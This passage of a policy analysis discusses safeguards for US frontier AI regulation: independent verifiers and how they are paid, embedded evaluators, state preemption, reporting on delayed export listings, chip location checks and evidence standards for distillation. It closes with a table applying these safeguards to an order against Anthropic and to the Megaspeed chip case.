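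Congress could vote on orders as well as be notified of them. The Center for American Progress suggests a possible congressional override, which neither bill contains. Judging by the record on arms sales, a resolution of disapproval would rarely survive a veto. Congress would have more power if orders ended after 90 days unless it voted to extend them, but if it deadlocked, an order could lapse while a real danger remained.

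Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Jay Obernolte, the Frontier Act's lead sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a vote on a combined AI package in December.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The Frontier Act would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of federal oversight. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for establishing this post in one line of its definitions, which says that the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. The bill provides no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so the holder could leave as abruptly as the director of CAISI did in April. Such protection might not survive in court, because the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to shield agency heads from the president.

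A duty to publish test results would be harder to undo quietly. The Frontier Act requires an annual report on safety incidents, but the incidents are anonymized and combined, so outsiders could not compare how two developers were treated.

The bill relies on private organisations for most testing. Each very large developer would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress or soften it first. The verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

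Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that competition between verifiers will keep testing methods up to date. Having several verifiers would also keep one official's opinion from deciding every case. But the developer chooses its verifier and would presumably pay it, so verifiers may also compete to be lenient. For the simpler yearly audit of large developers, the bill forbids the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the result, but the auditor would still have an interest in being hired again. The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to later regulations.

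An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are chosen and paid strongly affects how truthfully they report. Factories there hired their own auditors to measure pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

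Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model, but the conflict of interest is the same. Congress could have the Under Secretary assign verifiers from the licensed pool and pay them through a levy on developers. This would give the Under Secretary some power over developers, though random assignment would limit it. The larger problem is a shortage of people who can do the work. If only three organisations were competent and one had recently advised the developer, only two would be left to choose from at random. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report each year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are.

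Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in the laboratories in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to accepting them before any law required it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could observe how it trains a model and uses it internally, which a test just before release cannot show. An organisation with evaluators in several laboratories could also compare them by the same standard.

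Nuclear regulation shows how a government can do this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every operating power plant and normally moves them after no more than seven years, to keep them from becoming too close to the staff. In bank supervision, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that the New York Fed's examiners had become too deferential to the banks where they worked. Under a voluntary promise, a developer could also end the arrangement or choose evaluators it liked. The scheme would be a stronger safeguard if a developer had to publish its reason for dismissing an evaluator.

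State laws could provide a check outside the president's control. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but lets them choose which ones. Illinois and New York also have frontier safety laws. Saxena reports, citing the office of co-sponsor Lori Trahan, that the Frontier Act would replace all three states' laws with federal rules. A single standard would spare developers conflicting audits. But the bill would displace state audit requirements as soon as it became law, while its own audits would begin a year later and its licensed verifications later still. Keeping the state requirements in force until the federal audits began would avoid that gap.

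Under the bill, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers that broke the transparency rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A state could then sue even if federal officials ignored a violation by a company they favoured. However, a lawsuit by the US attorney general would take precedence, and only the federal government could enforce an emergency order.

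### Reporting decisions not to act

Courts offer little help when an agency decides not to enforce the law, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should generally not review such decisions. Congress could instead require the agency to report them.

For the Entity List, this would need only a small addition to existing procedure. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defence and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, votes on proposed additions, and the regulations give it 30 days to do so. Bessent's complaint that Commerce "has the pen" suggests that the other departments still cannot complete a listing without it. BIS could be required to tell the relevant congressional committees, in confidence, about any proposal left unresolved after 60 days. The report would show how each department had voted and whether the delay was due to weak evidence,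 a criminal investigation or diplomacy.

Under such a rule, officials could still wait, but they would have to give a reason. The rule would take up staff time at an understaffed agency, and a leak could warn a suspect. Officials might also avoid the duty by informally agreeing not to propose a listing, so a department that wanted one would need the right to put its proposal on the record.

A log of contacts with companies would complement these reports. In many proceedings, the Federal Communications Commission already requires companies that lobby it to file a public summary of each meeting, usually within two business days. In an export investigation, the log would have to stay confidential for longer. Such a log would have established when Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS and what he or she asked for.

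Chip location checks would reduce how much enforcement depends on officials deciding where to send inspectors. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed to require them for exported advanced chips. One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance from the server has an upper limit:

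distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 300,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres away. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in China, whose nearest large island is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is farther away, because a poor connection also causes delay, so officials would have to investigate before imposing a penalty. Someone could also extract the chip's key and answer from another machine.

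The check would apply equally to every chip, so it would protect well against selective inspection. But it would show where a chip is, not who uses it, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia would pass. Through regular checks, the chipmaker, and perhaps the US government, would also learn where each customer keeps its hardware. China has already accused Nvidia of building back doors into the H20, and would probably cite such checks as confirmation.

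Distillation controls lack an agreed standard of proof. A developer can close an account on suspicion, and officials can add a company to the Entity List if they have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it threatens American interests. Freezing a company's assets does far more damage than closing its account, so it should require stronger evidence. For the most severe penalties, officials could require both account records and signs in the student model that it was trained on the teacher's outputs. An independent expert would check both, and the company would have a chance to reply.

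The US International Trade Commission, which hears complaints about imports made with stolen trade secrets, lets an accused company's outside lawyers see confidential evidence under a protective order that forbids them to show it to their client. Using this procedure for distillation accusations would let Chinese developers respond through their lawyers without learning how to evade detection. It would be slower than an Entity List vote, and officials could not use it for evidence from secret intelligence sources. A common standard would also have to apply to American developers that distill other companies' models, or the largest difference in treatment would remain.

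International schemes could deal with favouritism between countries, which domestic safeguards mostly do not cover. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods, acts by consensus and includes Russia, so it is unlikely to settle rules for frontier AI soon. A smaller group could agree to recognise one another's evaluations and give hospitals or banks in member countries access on the same criteria. Its members would then have a way to object if Washington admitted one ally's companies and excluded another's, but countries outside the group would gain nothing.

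### The June order and Megaspeed under these rules

The safeguards would have affected the order against Anthropic and the delay over Megaspeed very differently:

| Safeguard | Order against Anthropic | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Public 0Y521 control | Same threshold for GPT-5.5 | No change |
| Frontier Act emergency procedure | Written basis and conditions for lifting the order, but probably no court ruling | No change |
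| Kill Switch Act | No grounds for an order under this Act, but export law still available | No change |
| Congressional review of chip licences | No change | Probably no change |
| Report on unresolved listings | No change | Congress told of the dispute months earlier |
| Log of contacts with companies | A record of Amazon's warning | A record of Nvidia's approach to BIS |
| Chip location checks | No change | Evidence on whether chips had moved, but not on who rented them |

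A public control would have changed the June case most. BIS would have had to describe the dangerous ability without naming Anthropic. OpenAI would have needed a licence too if GPT-5.5 had the same ability, and if it did not, the published threshold would have resolved the most serious doubt about equal treatment. Legion's developers in Canada might have kept their access if BIS had exempted Canada as it did in 2020. However, officials could hardly have written the description in the one day between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and Lutnick's letter.

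The Frontier Act would have allowed an order that quickly, but Lutnick would have had to explain the urgency, describe the risk and say what Anthropic could do about it. The minor, known flaws in Amazon's demonstration would have been weak evidence of an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, though officials might have pointed to what a better jailbreak could unlock. Because the order lasted only 18 days, it would have ended before any court could review it.

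Lutnick could also have sent the same letter under export law and argued that his stated reason, the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, was a different danger from an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic could have sued immediately to show that they were the same danger. It could therefore have gone to court sooner over an order that bypassed the Frontier Act than over one that followed it.

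Almost all the bills restrain officials who act, but the problem with Megaspeed was that Commerce did not act. The AI OVERWATCH Act might not have helped either, because it provides for review of proposed licences for named adversaries, and Megaspeed bought its chips as a Singapore company. Reports on unresolved listings would have mattered more. Other departments reportedly began pressing Commerce in the autumn of 2025. If one of them had made a formal proposal then, a 60-day rule would have brought the dispute to Congress by about the start of 2026. Commerce could have answered that it was protecting the truce with China. Congress could then have asked whether Commerce was holding back comparable listings for the same reason, and why Trump's reported approvals in May and August had not changed its mind.
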